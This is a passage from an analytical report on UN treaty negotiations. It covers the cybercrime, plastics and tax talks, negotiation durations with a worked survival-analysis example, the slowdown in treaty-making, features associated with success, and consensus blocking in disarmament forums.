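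Counting forests as a failure lowers the rate for the main list from 12 of 12 to 12 of 13, or 92%. This correction is too small, because other subjects have also remained at the discussion stage and nobody has a full list of them. The 11% rate for disarmament experts is a better basis for forecasting the outcome of a new discussion process than any rate for negotiating committees.

### Cybercrime

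Supporters of a cybercrime treaty won a vote to start negotiations while an expert group was still studying cybercrime. The General Assembly had asked for the group in December 2010 to study the problem and consider new national and international responses. The group first met in Vienna in January 2011. A 2013 draft study listed a new global treaty among the options, but governments never endorsed the study.

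The disagreement was mainly about whether the world already had a suitable treaty. The Council of Europe had adopted the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001, and 82 countries have joined it, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria, according to Meduza. Western governments wanted more countries to join. Russia is the only Council of Europe member that never signed, and its representatives thought one of the convention's articles infringed on national sovereignty. Russia presented its own draft in July 2016, at a forum for heads of security services, and sent a text to the UN the following year.

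In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a negotiating committee, so only 41% of members supported the mandate. The expert group continued until April 2021 without recommending a treaty, and by then its advice no longer mattered much.

The business and human rights treaty also started with the votes of only a minority of members, and governments are still negotiating it after 12 years, while the cybercrime committee finished in five. One likely reason is that opponents of a cybercrime treaty took part in the negotiations and reshaped it. Russia had wanted broad political offences such as extremism, but the final text deals mostly with hacking, fraud and the sharing of electronic evidence. The committee agreed the text by consensus in August 2024, after Iran lost votes to remove several human rights safeguards. A narrow vote for a mandate is therefore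 a weaker sign that negotiations will stall if the governments that lost the vote are willing to negotiate.

Governments have been slower to join the treaty. Ninety-six countries have signed it, but only three have ratified it, and 40 ratifications are required, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed. In January 2026 the committee could not agree on rules for future meetings of the treaty's parties because governments disagreed about how far outside organisations could take part, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

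Some governments already want a protocol. Russia has again proposed offences such as extremism, and China wants states to criminalise the intentional use of AI to spread false information. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want evidence that the convention or other existing law is insufficient. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate.

### Plastics

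The plastics committee had a strong mandate but missed its deadlines. The process followed the usual sequence of expert study and then negotiation. Experts studied marine litter and microplastics from 2018 to 2020, and in March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, agreed to negotiate a legally binding treaty covering the full life cycle of plastics, from production to disposal. The Assembly hoped to finish by the end of 2024.

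The plastic pollution treaty talks in Busan, South Korea, were meant to be the last, but they ended without a treaty in December 2024 (PINA, *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*, 2024). A further session in Geneva also failed (PINA, *Historic missed opportunity, plastic treaty talks end in Geneva with no deal*, 2025).

Governments agreed in 2022 to negotiate a plastics treaty without agreeing on its purpose. About 100 countries want it to address the growth of plastic production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and would rather the treaty deal with waste. The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. Both sides could vote for the mandate because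 it used the phrase "full life cycle".

The committee's chair, Julio Cordano, has spent 2026 meeting heads of delegations informally. His new paper sets out options for the treaty's articles, including wording that would exclude plastic production from the treaty's scope. Environmental groups say this gives oil producers what they want, while a plastics industry association called the paper a positive procedural step. Delegates will discuss the paper in the second week of December and resume negotiations in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

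Negotiators who missed their deadline have usually still finished the treaty. The pandemic agreement came a year late, the cybercrime committee needed an extra session, and the high seas conference finished three years after its planned end. The plastics talks will be more than two years late in March 2027, and they are more clearly divided over what the treaty should cover than any of those three were.

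The committee could probably finish sooner by leaving production out. Di Filippo and colleagues write that vague or general obligations make a treaty easier for many states to ratify, while firmer commitments may attract fewer. This trade-off also affects what a forecaster can infer from the high success rate. A count of adopted treaties gives the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions, the same weight as the mercury convention, which bans specific products.

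### Tax

The tax committee is still on schedule. Its sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Three more sessions will follow in 2027 before the text goes to the General Assembly that September, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The committee is writing a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on settling disputes.

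African governments, led by Nigeria, pushed for the treaty because they thought rich countries had too much control over tax rules made at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States were among the few countries that voted against the terms of reference. The United States walked out in 2025. No other government had followed by July of that year, according to Di Filippo and colleagues. Bajpai reports that the US government intends to reject whatever the committee produces, partly because the process has moved away from consensus. So the supporters have a good chance of adopting a convention, but it may not bind the country where most of the largest technology companies are based.

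## How long did the successful processes take, and has treaty-making slowed?

The 12 major UN committees that have finished a treaty since 1990 took a median of 38.5 months from mandate to adoption. Counting from the first expert meeting, the median was four years and eight months. The treaties then took about two and a half years to enter into force. These figures cover only processes that succeeded, so they understate how long a new process is likely to take.

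Treaty-making has also slowed. The UN's list of deposited treaties has 41 new ones from the 1990s and 14 from the 2010s, and negotiations now typically take longer.

### From the first meeting to a binding treaty

The table gives the intervals in months for the 12 committees, using the dates from the previous section.

| Treaty | First expert meeting to adoption | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
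|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 17 | 22 |
| Biodiversity | 42 | 36 | 19 |
| Desertification | No earlier meeting | 18 | 30 |
| International Criminal Court | About 72 | 31 | 48 |
| Persistent pollutants | 59 | 51 | 36 |
| Organised crime | 33 | 23 | 34 |
| Tobacco | 43 | 48 | 21 |
| Corruption | 27 | 34 | 26 |
| Mercury | 133 | 56 | 46 |
| High seas | 208 | 96 | 31 |
| Cybercrime | 167 | 60 | Not in force |
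| Pandemics | 56 | 41 | Not in force |
| **Median** | **56** | **38.5** | **30.5** |
| **Middle half of cases** | **42–133** | **27–54** | **22–36** |

For tobacco and corruption, the first interval is shorter than the second because experts met only after the mandate.

The time from a mandate to a treaty is much easier to predict than the time from a first expert meeting to a treaty. Half of the negotiations took between 2.25 and 4.5 years from the mandate, while the middle half of the intervals from the first expert meeting ranged from 3.5 to 11 years. Most of the extra variation comes from the wait for a mandate. The processes on mercury, cybercrime and the high seas took the longest overall, and more than half of the time in each passed before the mandate.

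The median UN human rights treaty took six years, while the three CCW protocols each took less than two and a half years from the start of expert work. The five disarmament treaties that followed UN expert groups came three to eight years after the first expert report. No disarmament subject has produced its first treaty more than eight years after that report, but in other fields, the high seas and cybercrime treaties came after longer waits.

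The time between adoption and entry into force varies more than the table suggests. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force less than nine months after its adoption in 1967, while the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took almost 12 years, according to the dates in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021).

The United Nations review of treaty-making suggested that the consensus rule in the UN's outer space committee might prolong negotiations, but that states then accepted the resulting treaties sooner. The cybercrime convention, also adopted by consensus, has not followed that pattern, with only three ratifications in nearly two years.

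### Why the median success understates the wait

The median of 38.5 months counts only negotiations that produced a treaty. It leaves out those still running, which are more likely to be slow. The plastics talks, for example, have lasted 57 months, longer than 10 of the 12 successful negotiations.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, deals with this problem. It counts each open case for the time it has been observed, without assuming that the case will succeed or fail. The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, can be calculated by hand.

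The example below uses eight negotiating mandates granted since 2009. Five led to a treaty and three are still open. Time is measured from the date of each mandate. Each time states adopt a treaty, the calculation finds what share of the negotiations still running continued past that point. Multiplying the shares up to that point gives the estimated proportion of negotiations that have no treaty by then.

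| Months since mandate | What happened | Negotiations still running just before | Share that continued | Estimated proportion without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Tax: still open | 8 | – | 100% |
| 40 | Arms trade: treaty | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 41 | Pandemics: treaty | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 56 | Mercury: treaty | 5 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 57 | Plastics: still open | 4 | – | 57% |
| 60 | Cybercrime: treaty | 3 | 2/3 | 38% |
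| 96 | High seas: treaty | 2 | 1/2 | 19% |
| 150 | Business and human rights: still open | 1 | – | 19% |

The last figure is 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 4/21, or 19%. Of the open cases, the tax talks are not in any of the fractions because they have run for only 24 months, less than the quickest treaty took. The plastics talks are counted as still running in only the first three fractions, at 40, 41 and 56 months, while the business talks are counted in all five.

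The estimated chance of a treaty within five years is 62%. It would be 80% (4 of 5) if the open cases were left out and 50% (4 of 8) if they were counted as failures. The estimated median time to a treaty is 60 months, compared with 56 for the five finished treaties alone. Adding the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which states negotiated within seven months of the mandate, would leave the median at 60.

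The method assumes that an open negotiation is as likely to finish later as others that have lasted as long, which is doubtful for talks that have broken down. If the plastics talks never produce a treaty, the estimated proportion of negotiations without a treaty after eight years rises from 19% to 29%. The estimates in the later rows are also uncertain because they rest on two or three cases.

For all 14 main committees, the same calculation raises the median only from 38.5 months to 41, because just two are still open. The correction matters far more for expert groups. So few disarmament subjects led to a treaty that the estimated proportion without one never falls close to half, and no median wait can be estimated. Using the successful cases to predict that a new expert group would deliver a treaty in about five years would be misleading, because most groups never deliver one.

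### What statistical studies have found

Political scientists have studied the length of negotiations with larger samples. Gilligan and Simonelli found little systematic evidence on how states bargain over multilateral agreements, so they introduced a database of 170 agreements in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006). The database records how long the talks took, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

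Simonelli (2011) analysed 168 agreements in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. Organisations may be able to speed up work on subjects such as health, where governments accept their expertise, but not on weapons. Or they may tend to make the first proposal on the security questions that governments find hardest. The pattern is useful for forecasting under either explanation, but a campaigner deciding who should table a draft needs to know which is right.

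*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Talks lasted twice as long for agreements without an end date as for those with an end date or a short expected life. The paper argues that governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Another possible reason is that many agreements with end dates renew earlier ones. For example, states have concluded seven cocoa agreements through the UN since 1972, and negotiators of the later ones did not have to start from nothing. Most UN conventions on global problems have no end date, so they belong to the slower group.

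Trade agreements offer the most detailed evidence. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), examined 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the day governments announced that they would negotiate and the day they announced a deal. The average gap was 28 months. They then used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the rate at which talks finish at any given moment, among those still running:

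rate for a given negotiation = baseline rate × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the negotiation, and each β measures its effect. The coefficient for agreements between countries in different regions was −0.687, so they finished at about half the rate of agreements within a region. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of partners was −0.642, so doubling the number of partners cut the rate by about 36%. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. The countries' populations and existing trade between them made no measurable difference.

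These results are a poor guide to the UN. The formula implies that negotiations among 193 countries would finish at about one-twentieth the rate of negotiations between two. Yet the 12 UN committees took 43 months on average, only about 50% longer than the regional trade talks. One likely reason is that UN members negotiate largely in groups, such as the European Union and the developing countries, so there are far fewer separate positions than delegations.

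Moser and Rose also list the rounds of worldwide trade talks, which grew longer as more countries joined. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, and the eighth had 123 participants and took 91 months. The ninth, which began in Doha in 2001, had 153 participants and no deal after more than ten years. The finished rounds averaged 32 months, but that figure excludes the Doha round, which had already lasted longer than any of them.

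The three samples contain only agreements that governments concluded, so they cannot show how often talks fail. They can also mislead about what makes talks quick. For example, if large groups failed on all their hard subjects and finished only the easy ones, the concluded agreements would make large groups look faster than they are.

*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016) addresses part of this problem in a study of 198 trade negotiations, estimating first which countries start talks with each other and then how long the talks take. Countries with very different earlier trade agreements were less likely to start talks, but the differences did not affect how long talks took, although Lechner and Wüthrich had expected them to make negotiations longer. This fits the UN record, where strong disagreement often prevents a mandate, as it did on forests.

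They also found that democracies finished trade talks sooner, but only when the new agreement stayed close to what they had already accepted elsewhere. When an agreement required new commitments on about 19% or more of the provisions in their usual agreements, they became more hesitant. Services, investment, intellectual property and standards caused particular difficulty.

### Has treaty-making slowed?

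By 1980, states had concluded roughly 200 treaties through the UN in less than 35 years, or about six a year. About a quarter were amendments, extensions or protocols to other agreements, so roughly four a year were new.

Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, argued that formal international lawmaking had stagnated. They counted new treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, excluding protocols and amendments. There were between 34 and 37 in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. They found none for 2011, 2012 or 2013.

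A new count from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) supports a slowdown in treaty-making but not a complete halt. The list includes four new treaties from 2012 and 2013, on food assistance, the arms trade, mercury and inland freight ports in Asia. The last column of the table shows when states adopted the 23 treaties that came from the 29 UN committees in the previous section.

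| Period | New deposited treaties, Pauwelyn and colleagues | New deposited treaties, fresh count | Treaties from the 29 committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 34 | – | – |
| 1990s | 37 | 41 | 10 |
| 2000s | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| 2010s | – | 14 | 3 |
| 2020 to April 2026 | – | 5 | 3 |

Both counts show a sharp fall. The five treaties since 2020 amount to about eight a decade, a fifth of the rate in the 1990s. The counts differ slightly for the 1990s and 2000s, probably because the UN has added treaties to its list since 2014 and because it is not always clear which entries are new.

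Buys (2014), in *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*, found a similar drop for the United States, which joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the 2000s. Kravik writes that the number of new UN treaties never fell below 34 in any year before 2000, which makes the decline look far steeper than it was. The figure of 34 is for a decade, so the number actually fell from about three and a half a year to about two.

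Pauwelyn and colleagues gave several reasons for the slowdown. Treaties already covered most major subjects, and many governments had come to prefer informal arrangements. German ministries, for example, had to check whether an understanding short of a treaty would achieve the same goal. Bodies such as the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, made commitments without treaties. The researchers noted that governments had regulated newer subjects, such as the internet and finance, through informal rules from the start, and that in most of these areas nobody was discussing a treaty.

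*Treaty Stasis* (Israel, 2014) argued that the slowdown can be a sign of success, because governments need fewer new treaties once a subject has a working legal framework. Part of the decline does reflect a move to working within existing treaties. The 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, is missing from the fresh count because the UN lists it under the 1992 climate convention. But when Pauwelyn and colleagues included protocols and amendments, the total still fell by 29% between the 1990s and the 2000s, compared with 46% for new treaties alone. Success also cannot explain the lack of treaties on subjects that have no framework, such as how states may use cyberattacks.

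*Reports of the Death of Treaty Are Premature* (Trachtman 2014) cites growth in trade, investment and tax treaties and the small number of withdrawals. But the total can keep growing while governments add fewer treaties each year, and Pauwelyn and colleagues found that new bilateral treaties in the UN's records fell from 12,566 in the 1990s to 9,484 in the 2000s. A later UN report counted more than 73,000 treaties registered since 1945 and noted that governments had been submitting more of them. That increase is weak evidence about new lawmaking, because governments can register a treaty years after concluding it.

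Kravik, a Norwegian foreign ministry lawyer writing in a personal capacity, offered a different explanation. He found that governments still regularly tried to negotiate treaties, but rivalry between the major powers stopped them from agreeing. One example was an effort by Switzerland and the Red Cross to strengthen the laws of war, including rules on detention in civil wars. Consultations began in 2012, and by 2018 governments had abandoned the work without even a non-binding result. In a count of treaties, a failure like this looks the same as a lack of interest. Kravik thought the law of the sea was an exception, partly because its negotiators avoided forums that decide only by consensus.

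One of Kravik's forecasts allows a test of this view. In 2021 he thought the cybercrime talks were very unlikely to attract much participation beyond the 79 states that had voted to start them. Since then 96 states have signed the treaty, but few have ratified it, so his forecast was more accurate about the treaty's reach.

Governments are opening treaty negotiations more often than they did a decade ago, which supports Kravik's claim that they have not stopped trying. Of the 29 committees, three received a negotiating mandate in the 2010s, on the high seas, nuclear weapons and cybercrime. Five have received one since December 2021, on pandemics, plastics, tax, crimes against humanity and disasters.

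The negotiations are taking longer, though. Among the main committees, the seven treaties with mandates from before 2000 took a median of 31 months, and the five with later mandates took a median of 56. The samples are small, but the gap remains if the corruption treaty, whose mandate dates from December 2000, is counted in the earlier group. At the recent median pace, the tax committee, which got its mandate in December 2024, would finish in about August 2029. Its deadline of September 2027 allows 33 months, less than any of the five later treaties took.

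## Which features went with success?

The wording of the mandate is the best predictor of success visible in advance. Among mandates that name a treaty, whether any state voted against the mandate and whether it set a deadline also seem to help predict success. Narrow subjects, earlier declarations and recent shocks were no more common in negotiations that finished than in those that stalled. Organised campaigns were somewhat more common in those that finished, but the difference is too small to rely on.

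### Learning from failed negotiations

Most studies of international negotiations look at successful talks, according to Faure's *Unfinished Business* (2012), a collection of essays on failed ones. This can mislead, as it can in the studies of how long talks take. For example, campaigners may look essential to success even if they were just as active on subjects that never got a treaty.

In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) proposed comparing treaties with "nonregimes", subjects without a multilateral agreement. To keep the list manageable, they would include only subjects where governments could all gain from a treaty and at least one other condition favoured it. Coral reefs are one of their six examples. Scientists and campaigners wanted action, the United States, Japan, France and Australia supported international work, and no interest group opposed it.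 Yet governments had not begun to negotiate. One likely reason is that scientists could say little about how damage to one country's reefs affected other countries.

The main obstacles seemed to differ by field. On forests and coral reefs, governments lacked evidence of harm across borders. On competition policy and data privacy, the United States and the European Union did not want to change their own systems. On small arms and tactical nuclear weapons, some governments expected to lose more from a treaty than they would gain. Dimitrov and colleagues present this pattern as preliminary because it rests on two cases per field. An issue without a treaty may also get one later. Small arms were on their list, and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty now covers international trade in them.

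Newer studies count failed talks directly. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations* (Konken and Lee, 2021) examines trade and investment talks that the United States or Canada had begun since 1975. About half of the trade negotiations and a third of the investment negotiations failed. The *Trade Bargaining Dataset* similarly covers 23 countries in the Indo-Pacific between 1980 and 2020. These talks mostly involve a few countries, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the UN, but the data allow researchers to compare successes with failures.

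### The mandate's wording

When a mandate calls for a treaty, governments have already settled whether the result should be binding, a question they can otherwise argue about for years. The mandate also gives the chair a reason to produce a draft. The table combines the 45 subjects that disarmament experts studied with the 23 human rights drafting groups.

| Did the mandate mention a treaty or agreement? | Treaty | No treaty so far | Rate |
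|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 8 | 58% |
| No | 2 | 47 | 4% |

The gap appears in both fields, so it does not come from mixing them. The rates are 50% and 5% among the disarmament subjects, and 62% and zero among the human rights groups. Two of the eight unfinished cases in the first row date only from 2024 and 2025, and leaving them out raises that row's rate to 65%.

### Six other features

The next comparison covers 21 negotiations that all had a mandate for a treaty, to see what else matters. Twelve are the major committees that finished a treaty. The other nine started after 1990 and either ended without a treaty or were still unfinished after more than four years. They dealt with fissile material, verification for biological weapons, terrorism in general, human cloning, racism, business and human rights, the right to development, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and plastics.

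| Feature at the time of the mandate | Finished (12) | Stalled (9) |
|---|---|---|
| No state voted against the mandate | 11: all except cybercrime | 5: fissile material, biological weapons, terrorism, cloning, plastics |
| The mandate set a deadline | 6: climate change, desertification, persistent pollutants, corruption, mercury, pandemics | 1: plastics |
| The subject was one type of weapon, product, substance or practice | 3: persistent pollutants, tobacco, mercury | 4: fissile material, biological weapons, cloning, plastics |
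| A declaration, action plan or draft treaty already existed | 6: biodiversity, desertification, International Criminal Court, organised crime, corruption, cybercrime | 5: terrorism, cloning, racism, business, right to development |
| Campaigners and sympathetic governments had organised | 5: climate change, International Criminal Court, tobacco, mercury, high seas | 2: business, plastics |
| A shock had occurred in the previous two years | 2: International Criminal Court, pandemics | 2: terrorism, business |

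The table shows how common each feature was among the 12 successes and the nine failures. It cannot show the chance that a new negotiation will succeed, because the ratio of successes to failures depends on which cases were chosen.

The first two rows come from the decisions that created each committee, except for the corruption committee's deadline, which comes from its 2002 terms of reference. The other four rows required judgement, which may be influenced by knowing how a negotiation ended. Cloning, for example, looked like a narrow subject in 2001, but a coder who knows about the later dispute over medical research might call it broad. The clearest differences are in the two rows that required the least judgement, so hindsight is less likely to explain them.

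Hindsight also affects which negotiations count as failures. To address this, Konken (2021) applies a fixed rule in a study of trade talks: a negotiation has failed if the parties have not met for two and a half years. By that rule, only four of the nine stalled negotiations have failed, those on fissile material, biological weapons, terrorism and cloning.

Even the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. If votes against a mandate had no effect, a gap at least as large as the table's would still appear about 8% of the time, and the same is true of deadlines. Because the table covers six features, the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance could be as high as 40%.

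The cases also influence one another. The treaties on climate change, biodiversity and desertification all came out of the Rio conference of 1992 and its preparations. The UN's crime office in Vienna supported the talks on organised crime, corruption and cybercrime, UNEP ran those on pollutants and mercury, and WHO ran those on tobacco and pandemics. The 12 successes therefore come from about six settings, and a feature that several of them share may only reflect how the organisation that ran them usually works.

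### Support from the states most affected

A treaty is easier to finish if the governments that would have to change their behaviour want it. For forecasting, their views matter more than those of the states that suffer from the problem, though either group could be called the most affected. At the plastics talks in Busan in 2024, the countries most at risk from pollution rejected a weak text, according to The Independent's *Negotiators fail to agree on UN treaty to curb global plastic pollution*. At the next session, in Geneva, 20 to 25 states, mainly producers of oil and plastic, opposed global rules. Global Governance Forum's *After UN Talks Collapse, a Narrow Path to a Global Plastics Treaty* argues that a deal became impossible when China, India and Brazil also backed a text without global obligations.

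The vote on the mandate is the simplest measure of those views. Some states voted against the mandates for four of the nine stalled negotiations, compared with one of the 12 that finished. Western governments opposed the mandates on racism, business and the right to development, and Israel and the United States voted against the one on the Middle East.

A mandate adopted without opposition is a much weaker sign of success, since five of the stalled negotiations had one. Governments can agree to talks without accepting any particular outcome, as Pakistan did on fissile material and the United States did on verifying the biological weapons ban.

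*What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) suggests that a better sign of support is whether important states already have similar policies at home. It examines environmental, financial and human rights agreements and concludes that successful ones often build on such policies, and that negotiators need political buy-in early. Before governments negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the United States and others had already taken steps to cut use of these chemicals. For plastics, the evidence in 2022 was mixed, because many countries had banned some single-use products but few had limited production.

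They define success as a change in policy, so their findings do not apply directly to whether states adopt a treaty. The difference matters when Di Filippo and colleagues compare the Montreal Protocol with the 1985 Helsinki Protocol. The Helsinki Protocol required every party to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, whatever its circumstances, and Britain and the United States stayed out. The Montreal Protocol gave countries different timetables, and India and China joined after governments agreed in 1990 to help pay the costs. Both protocols count as successes in this report because states adopted them, but the Montreal Protocol worked much better.

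Studies of military alliances also suggest that agreement on the main aim is important. Poast studied talks between 1815 and 1945 and found that governments were more likely to form an alliance when their war plans were compatible. In *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Kim points out that a government desperate for an alliance will propose a plan close to its partner's, so the plans may look more compatible than they are. Poast's book also explains only what happened after talks began, a limit shared by comparisons of UN negotiations that already have a mandate.

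### Fit with existing institutions

O'Brien and Gowan also found that agreements did better when they adapted existing institutions. For example, during the financial crisis the G20 group of large economies expanded an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board instead of starting a new body.

The human rights record supports this. Groups told to write a protocol to an existing treaty finished in five of six cases, compared with three of seven for the other treaty mandates. The racism group could write either a convention or protocols, and counting it as a protocol case changes the figures to five of seven and three of six.

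Opponents can also use an existing treaty as a reason to refuse a new one, as they did for years on cybercrime and the high seas. The attempt to add verification to the existing biological weapons treaty failed.

### Deadlines

A deadline should help because negotiators often hold back concessions until they have to decide. The climate committee had to finish before the Rio conference, which governments could not easily postpone. In the plastics talks, governments postponed the end date.

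Deadlines were more common among the finished negotiations, but the difference may partly reflect which organisation ran them. UNEP set deadlines for pollutants, mercury and plastics, while none of the stalled talks on human rights or weapons had one. Governments are also more willing to set a date when they expect to agree. A short deadline can do harm. *No Consensus, No Treaty* (Einhäupl and Del Savio, 2025) attributes the failure of the plastics talks in Geneva to wide differences, complex issues and too little time. The original plastics mandate allowed 33 months, less than the median of 38.5 months for the successful committees.

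### Narrow subjects

A narrow subject gives negotiators fewer points to settle. Konken and Lee found that the scope of negotiations and changes of government were among the main determinants of failure. Trade agreements cover more issues than investment treaties, and talks on them failed more often. The terrorism committee finished all three of its treaties on particular acts but not its general treaty on terrorism.

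Narrow subjects did not go with success in the 21 UN negotiations. Only three of the 12 successes had a narrow subject, compared with four of the nine stalled talks. A likely explanation, from O'Brien and Gowan, is that broad agreements often require little of states, as the 1992 climate convention did. Governments may find it easier to adopt a broad, vague treaty than a narrow one that would stop them from doing something they value, such as producing fissile material.

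Breadth can also help by letting governments bargain across issues. *Does Issue Linkage Work* (Poast 2012) compared failed and successful alliance talks in Europe between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. The package of four subjects on the high seas worked similarly. The chair of the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court also chose a package deal, because governments would not commit to one part of the text before seeing the rest.

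### Earlier declarations and drafts

An earlier text can give negotiators agreed definitions and a starting point. It can also satisfy governments that might otherwise have wanted a treaty. About half of the finished negotiations had an earlier text, as did about half of the stalled ones, so these effects may cancel out.

The result depends on what counts as an earlier text. If only draft treaties count, four of the 12 finished negotiations had an earlier text, compared with one of the nine stalled ones, so a draft may help slightly. But none of the draft articles that the International Law Commission has completed since 2001 has become a treaty.

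Declarations are even weaker evidence that a treaty will follow. Of the nine declarations that human rights groups wrote, only the one on disappearances has led to a treaty. Konken and Lee found a similar pattern in trade, where the United States signed 54 short framework agreements that were meant to lead to deeper ones but rarely did.

### Coalitions and campaigners

An organised coalition can keep a subject on the agenda, supply drafts and make it embarrassing for governments to refuse. O'Brien and Gowan give much of the credit for the International Criminal Court to a large group of "like-minded" states, supported by non-governmental organisations. The group was big and diverse enough to complete the treaty despite the reservations of the United States.

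But organised crime and corruption became the subjects of treaties without a comparable movement, and many human rights groups opposed the cybercrime treaty. About 100 governments and a worldwide campaign have not been enough to produce a plastics treaty. Campaigners also choose their causes, and World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* introduces a book on why only some issues attract global attention. If campaigners prefer causes they expect to win, a coalition is partly a sign that a treaty already had good prospects.

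Coalitions can also look for a better forum. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed effort there and got a treaty elsewhere, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. The campaign on autonomous weapons stayed for two CCW review cycles, or ten years. A coalition may therefore raise the chance of a treaty on a subject more than the chance of one in a particular forum.

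### Shocks

A disaster draws leaders' attention and makes inaction harder to defend. This seems to help governments start negotiations more than it helps them finish. WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty 15 months after an expert panel first met on Covid-19, whereas the same step took 77 months for mercury and 112 for the high seas.

Other shocks did not lead to treaties. The Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people in 2013, a year before the mandate for a treaty on business and human rights, which is still unfinished. In late 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, a few months after the US government had rejected the draft on verifying the biological weapons ban, but the talks did not resume. O'Brien and Gowan found that the G20 acted quickly during the financial crisis, but cooperation weakened as governments'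 sense of urgency faded. Negotiations that last several years can easily continue after the urgency that started them has gone.

### Do mandates cause success or reflect it?

A mandate could help to produce a treaty by bringing governments together with a text and a timetable, or it could merely show that enough of them already wanted a treaty. If mandates cause treaties, supporters should win a mandate by any means available, including a narrow vote, but if mandates only reflect support, a narrow win will achieve little.

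The UN Forum on Forests offers evidence that mandates reflect what governments want. When states created it in 2000, they deliberately gave it no power to make policy. Dimitrov, who observed its sessions, found that both sides had reasons for this. Opponents of a forest treaty, such as the United States and Brazil, wanted to keep control of their own policies, while supporters, such as Canada and France, thought a fruitless forum would prove the need for one. The weak mandate resulted from this disagreement, so rewriting it would probably not have produced a treaty.

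Contested mandates are a better test because they help separate the effect of a mandate from that of general support. Since 1990, at least six treaty mandates have passed despite serious opposition, covering cybercrime, nuclear weapons, racism, business, the right to development and the Middle East. Two of the six led to treaties. Opponents of the cybercrime mandate joined the talks and reshaped the text, while the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the nuclear weapons talks and other states adopted a ban without them in 2017. Two out of six is far above the 4% rate for subjects whose mandates did not mention a treaty, so a treaty mandate probably has some effect of its own, but it is well below the rate for treaty mandates that nobody opposed.

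Broad support without a working negotiation has not produced a treaty. In 2012 a large majority of states supported expert talks on fissile material, but negotiations could not start because the forum for them required consensus. Most states that spoke on crimes against humanity in 2021 wanted a treaty process, but the General Assembly did not decide to hold a negotiating conference until December 2024, and the first session is not until 2028.

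What happens after a mandate is granted also affects the outcome. Global trade talks in Seattle and biosafety talks in Cartagena both collapsed in 1999, but governments agreed on a biosafety protocol in Montreal in 2000 and launched a new trade round in Doha in 2001. An article from LSE attributes the later successes to better management of the negotiations. The quality of management is hard to judge before the result is known, and governments failed to finish the round they launched in Doha. Still, the biosafety case shows that the same governments can fail and then succeed on the same subject within a year, without any change in the features a forecaster could have listed at the start.

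## What happens when one state blocks consensus?

Since 1990, consensus rules have let one or a few states stop work on at least ten weapons issues. On five of them, other states adopted a treaty anyway, either through a General Assembly vote or in a separate conference. The five were nuclear testing, the arms trade, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and a ban on nuclear weapons. The other five still have no new treaty: fissile material, anti-vehicle mines, verification of the biological weapons ban, weapons in outer space, and guarantees that nuclear powers will not attack states without nuclear weapons.

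The list leaves out autonomous weapons, which the CCW's experts are still working on. It probably also misses subjects that supporters quietly dropped after a block, so the true success rate is likely below 50%. Each of the five treaties lacks at least one permanent member of the Security Council.

### How consensus works in practice

A state can block consensus by asking for a vote, which counts as a formal objection, according to Ebo and Prizeman. A state that dislikes only part of a text can record its reservations instead. Britain and France did this in 2013, when they disputed a resolution's claim that disarmament and development have a "symbiotic relationship".

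Governments want consensus on security questions because disarmament affects their means of defence, and because an agreement that leaves out the states with the weapons may achieve little. Consensus also gives negotiators wording they can reuse later with less argument. In 1978 the General Assembly called for a single disarmament negotiating forum of limited size that would decide by consensus, which became the Conference on Disarmament. When its members discussed reform in 2013, the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Algeria raised concerns about reinterpreting the consensus rule, according to Reaching Critical Will.

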